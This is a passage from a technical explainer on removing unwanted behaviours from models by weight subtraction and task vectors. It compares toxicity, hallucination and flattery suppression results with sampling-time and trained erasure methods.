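The coefficients are the same as in plain subtraction of log-probabilities, but here they multiply weights. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no longer to run than the original. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large, using 1,000 outputs and the Detoxify classifier:

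| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Training a model to predict toxic comments badly has no natural stopping point, and it destroyed the model. Subtracting the task vector removed five sixths of the toxic outputs and raised perplexity only slightly. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing. *DExperts* also used GPT-2 Large, but its figures aren't comparable because its tests measured both toxicity and perplexity differently.

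Subtracting weights usually gives a different result from subtracting log-probabilities, because a network multiplies weights and passes the results through nonlinear functions. Suppose a network's logit for an insult is the product of two weights, both equal to 1 in the base model. If toxic tuning raises both to 1.5, the logit rises from 1 to 2.25.

| λ | Logit after subtracting logits | Logit after subtracting weights |
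|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 |

As λ grows, subtracting logits keeps making the insult less likely, but subtracting weights stops helping at λ = 2. At λ = 4, both weights are −1 and the insult is as likely as it was at the start.

The two methods nearly agree when the tuning changes the weights very little. If it raises both weights only to 1.05, the logits at λ = 1 are 0.8975 and 0.9025. In general, for a small change τ in the weights, each logit f changes in an almost straight line:

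f(θ − λτ) ≈ f(θ) − λ(f(θ + τ) − f(θ))

The right-hand side is the formula for subtracting logits. The leading error is λ(1 + λ)/2 times the curvature of f along τ, so it is ten times as large at λ = 4 as at λ = 1. Where the approximation holds, weight subtraction also tends to favour junk tokens, as the quotient target does, and it has no plausibility cutoff to exclude them.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, used CLIP image classifiers to test whether tuning is close to linear in the weights. It wasn't, because a linear approximation performed clearly worse on the tasks the models were tuned for. But subtraction worked better when they forced the model to be linear during tuning. For the largest classifier, subtracting as much as possible while keeping 95% of its accuracy on a control task lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.4%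 to 18.0% with ordinary tuning, and to 7.9% with linear tuning. Task arithmetic also worked best close to the original weights.

*Model soups* (2022) derives a similar approximation for averaging two models' weights instead of their logits. The approximation predicted the difference in loss between the two kinds of averaging well, except when the models had been tuned with a high learning rate. Subtraction is less protected against curvature than averaging because it goes beyond the two working models instead of staying between them.

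### Weight subtraction on newer language models

Like an anti-expert, a toxic task vector captures the comments' style as well as their toxicity. Contrastive weight steering, a 2025 method, tunes one copy of the model on replies that show an unwanted trait and another on replies that avoid it. It then uses the difference between the two copies, which cancels what the two sets of replies share, much as the expert in *DExperts* does for the two sets of comments. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) similarly removes the parts that a toxic task vector shares with other task vectors before subtracting it. The more vectors it used for this, the more slowly performance on control tasks declined.

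In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing method, tested contrastive steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used system prompts that told the models to be evil, make things up or flatter the user, and GPT-4.1 mini scored each trait from 0 to 100. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, on which the unedited models scored 77.1% and 78.5%.

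| Model and trait | Trait, unedited | Trait, task vector | Trait, contrastive | GSM8K, task vector | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, making things up | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama, flattery | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 79.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen, making things up | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
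| Qwen, flattery | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 79.8% | 80.4% |

Contrastive steering suppressed every trait more than the simple task vector did, but in two of the six cases it destroyed most of the model's ability to solve word problems. Someone testing only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, could have missed this damage, because accuracy there fell only from 68.3% to 64.2% in the worst case.

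The test may be harsher than necessary. Perin and colleagues set each strength to the value that best amplified the trait while keeping the text coherent, then reversed its sign. A strength chosen for subtraction might have avoided the collapses. The tested method also makes a small change by tuning and then multiplies it, in this case by 4 to 18, which can take the weights well outside the region where they behave linearly. But the multiplier alone doesn't explain the failures, since Qwen failed at 14 and did well at 18. Perin and colleagues' own method, which calculates a weight change from the model's internal activity without any tuning, never lowered the GSM8K score by more than six points when it suppressed a single trait.

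### Training compared with sampling-time subtraction

| | Subtraction during sampling | Trained dispreferred model | Erased Stable Diffusion | Weight subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra predictions per step | None or one for images, one for text | None beyond ordinary guidance | None | None |
| Who can undo it | Anyone who controls the software | Anyone who controls the software | Someone with the original weights, or who retrains the model | Someone with the original weights or the task vector, or who retrains the model |
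| How to change the strength | Change a setting for each request or step | Change a setting for each request | Train again | Recalculate the weights |
| Distribution it aims for | Quotient or complement target | Quotient of two tuned models | Quotient target, for the erased prompt only | No general formula; close to the token-by-token quotient for small changes |

With training, more of the computation happens once, before the model is used, and less happens for each output. Choi and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically takes more computation than changing the sampler, so it makes most sense for a service that will run the same edited model many times. The trained dispreferred model still runs at every step and needs extra storage, though the storage can be small if developers save only a compact change to the weights.

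An operator who keeps the original weights can reverse any of these edits. The difference between training the subtraction in and applying it during generation matters once other people have the model. Permanent erasure suits a developer who publishes weights and doesn't trust every user. It suits a service with varied customers poorly, because a medical illustrator and a children's app would get the same model unless the service ran two copies.

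ESD's single subtraction strength also has to work for every prompt, because the new model learns from a frozen copy that always subtracts at the same λ. The same training procedure could instead use posterior odds, which adjust the strength to each image. The frozen copy would supply predictions weighted by those odds, and the new model would learn to match them, provided the estimate of p(c|x) was good enough.
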